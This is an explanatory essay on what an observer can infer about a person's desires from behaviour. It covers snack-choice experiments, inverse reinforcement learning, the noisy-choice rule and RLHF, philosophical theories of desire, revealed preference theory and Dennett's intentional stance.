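# Modelled Wants and Real Desires: What an Observer Can Infer About What an Agent Wants

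## What it means to model someone as wanting something

To model someone as wanting something is to explain or predict what they do by assigning them a goal. Suppose someone has crisps and apples in the kitchen. They take the crisps on eight evenings out of ten and an apple on the other two, and they say they want to eat better. An observer, meaning anyone who models the person from outside, such as a friend, a scientist or an AI, can treat them as wanting crisps and will predict most evenings correctly. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether the observer has then found a real desire or only a useful description of the person's behaviour. A *modelled want* is the goal that the observer's model assigns, and an *underlying desire* is one the person has whether or not any observer's model assigns it.

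Real people behave like this. Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked 200 employees of firms in Amsterdam to choose a free snack to be delivered in a week. They could have fruit (an apple or a banana) or junk food (crisps, nuts or a chocolate bar), and ninety-nine picked fruit. A week later, the experimenters let everyone choose again. Of the people who had picked fruit, between 62 and 82 per cent now took junk food, depending on how hungry they were on the two occasions. Hardly anyone switched the other way. Weijzen, de Graaf and Dijksterhuis (2009), in *Predictors of the consistency between healthy snack choice intentions and actual behaviour*, found a smaller gap. They had 538 people choose a snack on paper and then take a real one the next day, from a different set of eight. Of those who had intended to eat something healthy, 24 per cent took something unhealthy.

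### Prediction, realism and guidance

An observer who says "this person wants crisps" might be making any of three claims. The prediction claim is that the person behaves as if they want crisps, so a model that includes this want accurately predicts what they do in the evenings. The realism claim is that the person has a desire for crisps and the model represents it correctly. The guidance claim is that an AI helping this person should act on the modelled want, say by ordering more crisps. People often confuse these claims because the same words express all three, but a model can predict behaviour well even if the person lacks the desire it describes, and acting on a desire can be a mistake even if the person has it.

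A model can predict what a person does by assigning them a want they don't really have. Suppose the crisps sit on the counter, the apples are at the back of the fridge, and the person comes home tired and usually eats whatever is nearest. A model that assigns a want for crisps predicts correctly on eight evenings in ten. But if someone swapped the two foods, the person would mostly eat apples, so plausibly they never had a desire for crisps, only a habit of reaching for the closest food. Some philosophers resist separating a model's predictive success from the reality of the want. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) attributes to Daniel Dennett the view that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, only a matter of how well a model of one fits it. Even on that view the crisps model looks poor, because it stops predicting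 well once the crisps are moved.

Now suppose the craving is real: the person feels it, at nine in the evening, and would cross the kitchen for it. It still doesn't follow that a helper should satisfy it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host concludes that the guest enjoys them and refills the bowl, while the guest is hoping that the host will put it somewhere else. (With a bowl of salad, the refill might be perfectly welcome.)

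They then build a mathematical model of an online platform whose users have the same trouble. Each user has an impulsive part, which moves on to the next item whenever the last one appealed to it, and a forward-looking part, which decides only when the impulsive part doesn't. A platform that wants its users to be happy, but measures only how long they stay, can lengthen their sessions while making them worse off. This result depends on the researchers' explicit choice to count the forward-looking part's preferences as the person's actual ones. Someone who at least sometimes counted the impulsive part's preferences instead would judge some of the same sessions differently.

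### Why the question became practical

For a long time people could leave this question open without much harm. A shopkeeper forecasting sales of crisps needs only the prediction claim, and philosophers can argue about realism for decades without practical consequences. Designers working on value learning, the project of having an AI learn what people want and act on it, can't leave the question open, because an AI that acts for someone has to aim at something. They must either have it aim at a modelled want or find something better. If the modelled want is wrong, the AI buys the wrong things or plans the person's week badly, and a more capable AI pursues the mistake more thoroughly. Charlie Steiner's 2019 post *Humans aren't agents* raised this worry with alignment researchers, arguing that there is no single true want for such a system to find.

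In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) describe an everyday version of this, a "smart" pantry that watches what its owner eats, learns the owner's preferences and keeps the kitchen stocked. For the person in the example, it would presumably order crisps. They object that designers train algorithms to predict one thing while hoping for another. For example, a recommender system predicts clicks, but its makers hope to have identified preferences.

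Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavior Latticing* that an assistant can work against its user by repeating or speeding up what the user already does, as when a student who wants to master a subject has ChatGPT do the homework. They built an agent that observed 12 people's computer use for at least four days, inferred their motives and proposed actions to match. The participants rated those actions as significantly better at meeting their underlying needs than the comparison actions, and just as useful in the short run.

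Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, went further and inferred life goals from a week of screenshots. Their 14 participants rated the accuracy of the inferred goals at an average of 1.25 on a scale from −3 to +3, which is respectable for inferences from screenshots. Yet the team does not think more data can always settle what a person's goal is. Someone who looks up schools and the cost of moving to another city may want a stable home for a growing family, or may want to leave a community where they no longer belong. The team therefore let users rewrite the goals. *Deep Personalization* (2026) is less cautious in its wording. Its prompt instructs a desktop assistant to turn a record of one user's behaviour into a model of the user's "underlying intentions". This wording treats the intentions as real states of the user, but the record primarily supports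 predictions of what the user will do.

### Policy, reward function and planner

Researchers who try to infer wants from behaviour split the problem into parts. A *policy* is the rule for what an agent does, or how likely it is to do each thing, in each situation. The person in the kitchen has a policy of choosing crisps with probability 0.8 and an apple with probability 0.2. A *reward function* (economists say utility function) is a numerical statement of how much the agent wants each outcome or action. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) add a *planner*, the process that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's good sense and biases. A planner and a reward function that together produce the observed policy are a *decomposition* of it. An observer who watches for long enough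 can learn the policy, but never sees the planner and the reward function separately.

Read and van Leeuwen give an arithmetical example in which the planner alone reverses a person's choice, while the reward function stays the same. Suppose fruit is worth 25 at the moment of eating and 200 afterwards, and junk food is worth 100 at each point. Fruit then totals 225 and junk food 200. Now suppose the person's planner counts everything that is not immediate at half its value. At the moment of choice, fruit comes to 25 + 100 = 125 and junk food to 100 + 50 = 150, so the person takes the junk food. When the person chooses a week ahead, the planner halves every value, so fruit comes to 112.5 and junk food to 100, and the person chooses fruit.

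*Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of methods that infer from behaviour a reward function that would explain it. (Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and finds good behaviour.) A machine could instead copy the policy without assuming that anybody wants anything, but *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that this can be unreliable in situations unlike those in the data. The policy in the kitchen, for example, leaves open what the person would do if someone put out a bowl of nuts. Similarly, Denmark has taxed new cars very heavily for so long that past records reveal little about what a tax cut would do. Economists therefore estimated what car owners want and simulated their choices under other tax rates. The largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of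 used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how drivers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery.

### The noisy-choice rule

To work backwards the observer has to assume something about the planner. A flawless planner won't do. Someone who wanted crisps more than apples and never slipped would take crisps every evening, and the two apples would have no explanation. Most researchers therefore assume a planner that usually, but not always, picks the better option:

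$$P(\text{option}) = \frac{\exp(b \times \text{utility of that option})}{\text{sum of the same expression over all the options}}$$

The number *b* measures how reliably the person picks what they want. At *b* = 0 the choice is random, and as *b* grows the person gets closer to always taking the best option. The rule's names include Boltzmann rationality, softmax and the logit model, and many papers write β for *b*.

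With two options the sum cancels when one probability is divided by the other, which leaves

$$\frac{P(\text{crisps})}{P(\text{apple})} = \exp\big(b \times (\text{utility of crisps} - \text{utility of apple})\big)$$

The person takes crisps with odds of 4 to 1, so *b* times the utility gap must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. The choices observed over the evenings determine only this product, so the observer can split it into a reliability and a gap in any number of ways.

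| Reliability *b* | Utility gap (crisps minus apple) | What the person wants more | Chance of crisps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.39 | crisps | 80% |
| 2 | 0.69 | crisps | 80% |
| −1 | −1.39 | the apple | 80% |

All three rows predict the same choices, so neither a thousand more evenings in the same kitchen nor a better measure of fit would distinguish them. Each row makes the observed run of eight crisps and two apples about seven times as probable as a coin-toss model does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) turns this sort of comparison into an exact score by varying *b* until a given utility function predicts the behaviour as well as it can. The first and second rows get the same score, because doubling *b* while halving the gap changes no probability.

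The difference between *b* = 1 and *b* = 2 is mostly harmless, like measuring in feet instead of metres. It matters when an observer compares how strongly two people want something, since one of them may just be more consistent. The reliability is not *identifiable* here, meaning that the data and assumptions do not determine a unique value for it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that researchers need some choices with known rewards to estimate it.

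In the last row, where *b* = −1, the person wants the apple but reliably errs, taking the wrong snack on eight evenings out of ten. The person's statement that they want to eat better gives this reading some support. An AI that relied on the first row would buy crisps, and one that relied on the last would buy apples. Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that for any reward function and any policy, some planner reconciles the two. In practice, researchers exclude the last row by convention. The same survey gives the range of the reliability, *b*, as zero upwards, and the usual model sets it to 1. Once *b* is positive, whatever the person picks more often is automatically what they want more, so the observer has assumed that the person wants crisps rather than discovered it.

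*b* may not measure anything about the person. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the rule from a person who settles for a good enough option. The larger the shortfall the person tolerates, the lower the *b*. Rawat and Rust describe how economists get the same formula from a chooser who never errs but who responds each evening to influences the observer can't see, such as a very salty lunch. If the person wants crisps, the two apples were lapses on the first derivation. On the second, the person wanted an apple on those two evenings, and *b* measures the observer's ignorance of the influences.

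The rule also handles systematic errors poorly. In the Amsterdam experiment, 74 per cent of the people who made both choices just after lunch picked fruit a week ahead, but the published switching rates imply that only about 30 per cent took fruit on the day. One utility gap and one positive *b* cannot produce both figures, because they make the same option more likely each time. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that noise is not enough to cover the ways people fail to act optimally. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), however, reports that a noisy model with a fitted *b* can approximate many known biases well enough to improve the inferred rewards. Both can be right, because an approximation may help on average and still miss a reversal like the one in Amsterdam.

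The rule now shapes commercial AI through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers from a language model and developers train the model towards the answers that the comparisons imply people prefer. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, state the premise that people have a hidden reward function behind their choices, "or that this is a reasonable modeling assumption", which allows either a realist reading or one concerned only with prediction. For their own method, they assume that true preferences exist and that bias can hide them. A second language model estimates how likely each human judgement is to reflect a cognitive bias, and they lower *b* for suspect judgements so that these count for less. Their formula keeps *b* between 0 and 1, so a suspect judgement can lose its weight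 but never counts as evidence for the opposite preference.

In their tests, this made the trained model favour unbiased answers more often, even when most of the training labels were biased. But they tested it on questions with a correct or least biased answer, such as whether a woman is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Nobody has such an answer for crisps and apples, and whether an observer should turn *b* down for the eight evenings or for the two depends on what the observer already takes the person to want.

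## What a desire is and how it could differ from behaviour

How far an observer can be wrong about what someone wants depends on what a want is. If wanting crisps is just being inclined to take them, an observer who knows all of a person's inclinations knows all of their wants. If wanting is a feeling, a judgement or an inner state, behaviour is only evidence of it, and the evidence may mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) introduces the rival theories with the example of Nora, who wants some tea. Nora will typically make herself a cup, feel an urge to do so if she has to wait, enjoy the thought of tea, find her mind returning to it and judge that tea seems a good idea. According to most of the theories, one of these effects is the essence of desire and the others usually accompany it.

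### Desire as a disposition to act

The most widely held theory, in its simple form, says that an organism desires *p* if and only if it is disposed to act in ways that bring *p* about, where *p* is a state of affairs such as eating crisps tonight. The definition mentions a disposition because people don't act on every desire. Janet may crave a mango but have none left and be unable to face going to the shops. An observer who just watches her will miss the desire, but could discover it by putting a mango within reach.

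On the simple theory, too many dispositions count as desires. A woman who stutters is disposed to act in ways that bring stuttering about, so on this theory she desires to stutter. Someone who grabs whichever snack is nearest would likewise desire the nearest snack. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on desire, describe a similar case from the philosopher Warren Quinn. Someone is disposed to switch on any radio they come across, but they don't enjoy doing it, don't do it to hear anything, and see no good in it. Quinn thought this person does not desire to turn on radios.

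To exclude such cases, many philosophers define desire relative to belief, so that an organism desires *p* if and only if it is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring *p* about. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, traces this picture to David Hume and notes that it defines desire by its role alongside belief, without requiring any particular feeling. The woman who stutters no longer counts as desiring to stutter, since she doesn't look for other ways to make herself do it. An observer can test for desire in this sense by blocking the usual route to a supposed goal and watching whether the agent takes another. Someone who wants crisps and finds none on the counter will look in the cupboard if they believe there are crisps in it, while someone who habitually grabs the nearest food will eat whatever is on the counter.

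Dennis Stampe devised a case that the belief-relative version handles badly. A tennis player believes that serving a certain way will produce a double fault, and the belief makes them so nervous that they serve that way. They are disposed to do what they believe will bring about a double fault, but they don't want one. A defender could answer that the definition requires a disposition to do *whatever* the player believes would bring it about, and this player probably wouldn't tap the ball into the net on purpose. I think that answer works for ordinary nerves, but it would fail for a player whose nerves made them fault in every way they thought of.

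Ruth Millikan and David Papineau repair the theory differently, by defining a desire as a state whose biological function is to produce action. A belief about double faults does not have the function of causing them. On this view, whether a state is a desire depends partly on how it acquired its function, which an observer cannot see by watching the player serve.

Some philosophers object to the action theory of desire on the grounds that people also act because they judge something good or obligatory, without desiring it. A parent might go to a school meeting out of duty alone, and would look exactly like one who was keen to go. Defenders of the theory can deny that a judgement alone moves anyone to act, or can add a further condition, such as a disposition to feel pleasure, that distinguishes desire from duty.

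The theory also seems to leave out some desires. A person can wish never to have been born, though nothing they could do would bring that about. Defenders reply either that this is a mere wish and not a desire, or that the person does have a disposition to act, although moderately reasonable people are unlikely to act on it. Other examples are common. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Marty, who would prefer that no hurricane strike Puerto Rico and that Apple's stock double in value, but who can choose neither. If attitudes like these are desires, someone who watches only what Marty does may never learn of them.

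A parent may be readier to act for a child's welfare when wide awake than when sleepy, and readier in a good mood than in a low one. It is more plausible that the desire stays the same and its effect on action varies than that the parent wants the child's welfare less every night. Yet measuring a desire's strength by its power to win out over other desires, as an action theorist naturally would, suggests the second conclusion. An observer who sees only the actions can't easily tell a change in the desire's strength from a change in its effect on action, much as the choices in the kitchen fixed only the product of the reliability *b* and the utility gap.

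### Pleasure, goodness and attention

On pleasure-based theories, an organism desires *p* if and only if it is disposed to feel pleasure when it seems that *p*, and displeasure when it seems that *p* is false. Galen Strawson supports this view by describing creatures who cannot act but can feel pleased or displeased at how things go. Some might be people who lost every disposition to act through neurological injury, and others are imaginary beings born without the capacity. Strawson thinks it natural to say that these creatures desire what would please them, although both action-based definitions imply that they have no desires. If he is right, they have desires but no behaviour for an observer to model.

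Some philosophers object to the pleasure theory on the grounds that people feel pleasure *because* they get what they want. A cause is distinct from its effect, so the desire would have to be something other than the pleasure. This objection does not rule out Strawson's creatures, since they might have another kind of desire that causes their feelings.

According to the oldest good-based theory, which Socrates may have held, to desire *p* is to believe that *p* is good. David Lewis attacked a precise version of this idea, on which a rational person is moved to make something true exactly as far as they believe it good. He showed that this leads to inconsistencies within a standard form of decision theory, because rational belief and rational desire change differently in response to evidence. Other philosophers have since tried to rescue the idea by reformulating it. Stampe and Graham Oddie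 avoid the problem by saying that to desire *p* is for *p* to *appear* good, as a stick in water can appear bent to someone who knows it is straight.

The two versions can imply different desires for the person in the kitchen. Suppose that at nine in the evening they believe the apple is the better choice, but the crisps look wonderful. They desire the apple on the belief version and the crisps on the appearance version. They take the crisps whichever version is right, so the observer records the same behaviour.

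Animals are a problem for good-based theories of desire. Rats seem to want to get away from cats, but they probably have no concept of goodness, nor anything like a perception of it. If rats can desire without representing anything as good, a defender of these theories needs to explain why people should be different.

T. M. Scanlon describes a kind of desire in which the thought of *p* keeps coming to a person in a favourable light, so that their attention goes insistently to what seems to count in favour of *p*. Scanlon offers this as enough for a desire, without claiming that every desire is like it. The account could cover desires that are dormant for months if it required only a disposition to have one's attention drawn in this way. A dieter who thinks longingly about crisps all evening but eats none would then want crisps, though an observer who recorded only what the dieter ate would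 have no sign of it. The theory may still be too narrow, because a desire can also draw attention to things that don't count in favour of its object. Katie, who wants Ohio State to win a football game, will notice news of the game and people talking about it, and these are not reasons for Ohio State to win.

### Inner causes and whole-person interpretations

Timothy Schroeder treats the nature of desire as something for science to discover. On Schroeder's learning-based theory, to desire *p* is to use representations of *p* to drive reward-based learning, an unconscious process in which outcomes adjust what an organism is later inclined to do. Carolyn Morillo had looked to the same dopamine system in the brain and concluded that its activity is pleasure, and that desires are episodes of pleasure. Schroeder takes pleasure to be one of the system's effects. (The evidence from neuroscience comes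 later.)

The learning theory implies that a creature could desire sunny days without enjoying them, minding clouds or being moved to do anything about the weather. Many people find that hard to accept. Schroeder's defenders can answer that scientists sometimes discover that a familiar thing lacks the features people most associate with it. If the theory is right, an observer can learn more by watching a creature repeatedly than by seeing a single choice, because learning changes behaviour over time. But a creature that cannot move would show no outward sign of that learning.

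On holistic theories, a creature desires *p* if it has enough of the usual features of desire, rather than one in particular. These include acting for *p*, taking pleasure in it, believing it good and attending to reasons for it. The threshold for "enough" is vague. Someone who keeps thinking that it would have been better never to have been born, and finds the thought a comfort, might well count as desiring this even though they do nothing about it. The woman who stutters has too few of the features to count as desiring to stutter, since she dislikes it and sees nothing good in it.

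Holists disagree about what kind of state a desire is. Functionalists hold that it is an inner state that plays enough of the right causal roles, which include being affected by beliefs and perceptions and helping to cause actions, feelings and thoughts. Interpretationists hold that it is a state of the whole organism, which has the desire because it behaves in enough of the relevant ways to justify an interpreter in assigning it. The interpreter follows general principles, such as treating people as choosing suitable means to their ends. Donald Davidson held a view of this kind, and Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the subject of the next section, is closely related.

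Suppose two people would behave identically in every possible situation. A single inner state makes the first go to the cupboard, the shop or a neighbour's house for crisps, while a set of unconnected habits happens to produce the same movements in the second. A functionalist can say that only the first person wants crisps. An interpretationist has to say that both do or that neither does, because nothing in the two people's behaviour could justify different interpretations. The two views can also differ over Strawson's creatures. A functionalist who gives enough weight to feeling can say that they have desires, but an interpretationist who relies on behaviour has none to interpret.

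### Revealed preference

Many economists have tried to avoid these disputes by defining preference through choice. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces this approach to a 1938 paper in which Paul Samuelson set out to rid economics of "the last vestiges of utility analysis". Economists widely believed at the time that utility was unmeasurable, so Samuelson wanted to derive their results about demand from restrictions on observable choices alone.

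The best-known restriction is the weak axiom of revealed preference. In its simplest form, it requires that someone who picks *x* when *y* is on offer never picks *y* when *x* is on offer. Someone who chooses crisps over an apple on Monday and an apple over crisps on Tuesday violates it. So the person in the kitchen has no strict preference that fits every evening, unless the observer describes the options more finely, for example as "an apple after a salty lunch".

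The weak axiom is not always enough. Suppose an observer sees someone choose crisps over an apple, an apple over nuts, and nuts over crisps, and never sees all three on offer together. No two of these choices conflict. But a utility function that fitted them would need

$$u(\text{crisps}) > u(\text{apple}) > u(\text{nuts}) > u(\text{crisps}),$$

which is impossible. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker closed this gap with a stronger condition that rules out such circles, and so recovered the whole of the standard theory of demand. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. A programme that began by trying to eliminate utility had ended up with methods for building it.

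Someone can use these methods and still believe that preferences are mental states which choices reveal. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer take a more radical position in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2011). Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, attribute three claims to them: economists should test theories only against evidence about choices; two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory; and a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some quantity. On this view, once a model captures all of someone's choices, asking whether they *really* want the crisps adds nothing to economics.

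Beck points out that an economist who holds this position can still tell a waiter that she prefers red wine to white and mean something about her state of mind. She claims only that "prefer" has a different, technical meaning in her models. Econlib (2006) finds Gul and Pesendorfer's essay strongest where it argues that findings about one subject can't refute a theory about another, any more than a study of cats could disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But it objects that they come close to making economics a separate subject by definition. That definition would not help anyone who wanted to know about the economist ordering wine rather than about her model.

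### Motives and beliefs behind a choice

Amartya Sen gave a well-known example of what choices don't reveal. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and politely takes the medium. When offered only the medium and the small, the guest takes the small. The guest has chosen each of these two apples when the other was available, which violates the weak axiom. No ranking of the apples fits both choices, but the guest doesn't seem confused. Dietrich and List give several explanations that imply the same choices: the guest may have preferences about apples *in a social setting*, follow a rule of politeness, or want the host's approval. These explanations would predict different choices in other situations, for instance if the host left the room.

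*Private and Public Preferences* considers a man who joins a riot against the government. His action reveals that he would rather riot than not, which is a truism, but not that he wants a change of government. He may have joined because he thought it dangerous not to. An observer who assumes he wants a change of government will expect him to vote against it in a secret ballot, and may be wrong.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman also objects that we can infer a person's preferences from their choices only if we know what they believe. Beck gives the example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi paste because he thinks it is avocado cream. Someone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi would make poor predictions about his next meal. More generally, many combinations of belief and desire can explain the same choice, so an observer has to know the belief to infer the desire, or the desire to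 infer the belief. If preferences were simply choices, the observer could identify the preference from the choice alone.

Critics add that a preference cannot explain a choice if the two are the same thing. "She chose the falafel because she preferred it" would then mean that she chose it because she chose it. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection assumes the wrong account of explanation. A unificationist holds that a theory explains by bringing many facts under a few patterns, and a single preference ordering can do that for thousands of choices. This reply seems good enough for an economist organising shopping data, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know what caused her to choose the falafel.

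### Thoma's defence and the case for mental states

Johanna Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) concedes part of Hausman's point but argues that the theory is still defensible. Thoma accepts that economists have to describe people's options in light of what those people believe, so that Sam, for example, chose "what looked like avocado cream". As Beck reports the proposal, the description must fit the agent's beliefs about the options, and must include any perceived feature that would change the agent's choice if they believed it absent. Economists would then need to know something about beliefs, but would not have to make claims about desires and other motives.

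Schwarz, in *Objects of revealed preference*, doubts that describing the options in a way that fits the agent's beliefs is enough to reveal their preferences. Suppose someone knows that one cup holds water and the other petrol, but mixes them up and picks up the petrol. "Taking a cup of water" and "taking a cup of petrol" both fit their belief about what is on offer, but an observer would be clearly wrong to infer that they prefer petrol. Belief also comes in degrees. Whether someone takes an apple that may be wax depends on how likely they think that is and how much they would mind.

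The observer must also decide which features to include when describing an option. Someone who takes an apple and leaves a banana may prefer apples, may want to leave the banana for a friend, or may like taking the thing on the left. If the observer includes every detail ("an apple, on a Monday afternoon in Paris"), the same option never comes up twice and the observer can't generalise from the choices. Economists commonly assume that people care only about bundles of goods. Schwarz thinks this assumption often misrepresents what people value, but knows of no good way to choose the features.

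Beck argues that Thoma's rule for choosing the features brings motives back in. The observer should include exactly those features that would change the choice, Beck says, because those are the features that the agent's preferences respond to. Thoma could answer that the observer can discover which features matter by varying them and watching the choices, without any theory of why they matter. That would keep motives out of the method, but it would take a great many choices, and the observer would still need some other way to learn what the agent believed at each one.

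Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the preferences in an economist's model are best read as summaries of choices, from which an observer can infer the more general desires that explain those choices. For example, a woman might drink coffee one day because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants steady nerves. To give her a consistent preference ordering, an economist has to rank options such as "coffee on a day without an important meeting". She may never have formed an attitude to anything so specific, though she likes coffee and wants to stay calm. Reading preferences as summaries of choices also lets the same theory cover choices made by habit, impulse or long deliberation, and even the choices of rats and pigeons.

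So Thoma's behaviourism allows for real desires and distinguishes them from modelled preferences. A model could predict every one of the woman's drinks without containing anything that corresponds to her wish for steady nerves.

Dietrich and List treat preferences themselves as real. Economists' best theories of choice require states that play the role of beliefs and preferences. In other sciences, researchers provisionally accept what their best theories require, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. Physicists accept electrons, though nobody sees them directly, and archaeologists use pots and pans to learn how people lived. Economics is a normal science, so economists should provisionally accept mental states too. Dietrich and List also insist that mind and brain are different levels of explanation, and they agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists should not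 try to replace preferences with brain processes.

This argument is fairly persuasive against inferring that something is unreal because it is unobservable. It supports the claim that preferences in general are real, but doesn't show that any particular one is. Several incompatible accounts fit the polite guest's choices, and Dietrich and List recommend deciding between them using new choice situations, psychological data and what people say about their reasons.

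Dietrich and List identify mental states largely by the role they play. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* objects that such functionalist hypotheses amount to hypotheses about dispositions to produce certain outputs from certain inputs. If so, the supposed mental state is close to what behaviourists already had in mind.

Beck defends the functionalist with a variation on the coffee drinker. Suppose an economist observes the woman only on days without meetings, and builds a model that always gives coffee a higher utility than tea. The model summarises her choices so far perfectly, but it is false as a claim about the mechanism behind them, because that mechanism would produce tea before a meeting. This does not settle the dispute, since Thoma counts what a person hypothetically *would* choose as well as what they have chosen. A behaviourist of that kind can also call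 the model wrong, and could prove it by observing the woman on one day with a meeting. The remaining disagreement is about a model that gets every actual and possible choice right.

The table assumes such a model. A model fitted to a few evenings of behaviour in a kitchen can be wrong whichever of these theories is true. "Possible" means that the modelled want can differ from the real desire only with some special arrangement of beliefs or inner workings, and "expected" means that the two would often differ in ordinary people.

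| Theory of desire | What the observer could still miss | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Action-based, simple | Nothing | Impossible |
| Action-based, belief-relative | Beliefs that, paired with a different desire, lead to the same actions | Possible |
| Pleasure-based | Feelings that don't lead to action | Expected |
| Good-based | What the person believes to be good, or what appears good to them | Expected |
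| Attention-based | Where the person's thoughts keep going | Expected |
| Learning-based | What drives the learning | Possible |
| Holistic, functionalist | Which inner state causes the behaviour | Possible |
| Holistic, interpretationist | Nothing, if the model is also the best interpretation | Impossible |
| Revealed preference | No preferences, though on Thoma's reading it could miss the desires behind them | Impossible for preferences, possible for desires |

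## Wanting as a pattern in behaviour: Dennett's intentional stance

If having a desire is just a matter of fitting a certain description, an observer with the best possible model of someone has nothing left to discover about what they want. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known version of this idea. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) contrasts two common pictures of belief, and the contrast applies equally to desire. On the realist picture, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that an outsider can guess and an examination could confirm. On the interpretationist picture, it is more like having style, and whether someone has it depends partly on what the speaker is interested in. Dennett thinks each picture is half right. Beliefs and desires are objective, but an observer can detect them only by treating something as a rational agent and checking how well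 that predicts its behaviour.

### Three ways to predict

Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone who takes the *design stance* ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing will do what its makers, or evolution, designed it to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but they would need the physical stance to predict what it would do if it were filled with liquid helium.

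An observer who takes the *intentional stance* treats something as a rational agent. They work out what the agent ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will pursue those wants in light of those beliefs.

The observer assumes that the agent believes the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has given it a chance to learn. For desires, the observer starts with those that need no further reason, such as survival, food, comfort, entertainment and the absence of pain. The observer then adds desires for whatever the agent believes is good for it, or believes is the best means to something else it wants. False beliefs and strange or self-destructive desires need a special explanation. The observer begins by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational and lowers that estimate when the agent's behaviour requires it.

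So the observer puts an idea of what the agent *should* want into the model before observing any behaviour. Dennett justifies this by saying that evolution designed people to want what they ought to want, an answer he calls true but uninformative. It works well for the desire for food in general but helps less with particular choices in the kitchen, because people plausibly evolved both an appetite for salt and fat and an interest in staying healthy.

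Speech lets an observer attribute much more specific desires. Nobody could tell from a diner's movements that they want a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy, but the diner can say so. Dennett warns that speech also makes people commit themselves to more than they wanted beforehand. Suppose a customer asks for baked beans and the waiter asks how many. Once the customer names a number, they have an interest in getting it, so stating the desire has partly created it.

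### The lectern, the Martians and the thermostat

An observer with enough freedom can fit beliefs and desires to anything. Dennett imagines that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The prediction that it will stay put is correct but worthless, because the observer already knew what the lectern would do and chose its beliefs and desires to match. Assuming that a chess player wants to win, by contrast, does help an observer predict what the player will do. Most positions allow a great many legal moves, but perhaps half a dozen are worth considering, and the observer can ignore the rest.

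Dennett argues that an observer who could predict people's behaviour from physics alone would still miss something real without the intentional stance. This answers a critic who says the stance is only useful to observers who know too little physics. Robert Nozick suggested imagining Martians who can predict every particle in a human body and so never need to think of anyone as wanting anything. Watching a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict each movement of the broker's fingers and each vibration of the vocal cords. But countless other movements, or another broker, could have placed the same order, and the market would have responded in much the same way. A Martian who doesn't see this doesn't know which facts about the broker made a difference.

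Dennett then has a Martian and an Earthling compete at prediction. Mrs Gardner answers the telephone, and her side of the conversation shows that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss and will pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only by calculating the whole journey, including the braking that avoids a collision five miles away, so the Earthling's success looks like magic to the Martian.

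Both stories are good evidence that physics alone would leave out a pattern that supports predictions. They don't yet show that fitting such a pattern is all there is to having a desire. Dennett thinks it is, and his thermostat example helps explain why. Nothing about a thermostat's mechanism concerns rooms or warmth in particular, because an engineer could attach it to other equipment and have it regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. An observer who says the thermostat wants the room warmer can therefore claim at most that it "wants" some A to be more F.

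Suppose an engineer gives a thermostat an eye that recognises shivering people, an ear, and enough knowledge of geography to conclude that Winnipeg is probably cold in December. It also learns to buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the mechanism would suit fewer other jobs, so fewer interpretations fit it. By the time the machine is as complicated as a person, only one interpretation is left in practice, though others remain possible in principle. Dennett thinks there is no point in this process at which the machine goes from merely seeming to have beliefs and desires to really having them.

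### When two interpretations do equally well

If we apply Dennett's criterion for belief to desire, someone wants crisps if and only if the intentional stance reliably predicts much of their behaviour and the most predictive interpretation includes a want for crisps. Observers can choose whether to take the stance, but how well it works is, in his words, "perfectly objective". He is therefore less of a relativist than *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* suggests when it credits him with the view that nothing is an agent independently of an observer. Dennett admits that he sometimes invited that reading, but he rejects the idea that something could have beliefs from one observer's point of view and lack them from a cleverer observer's.

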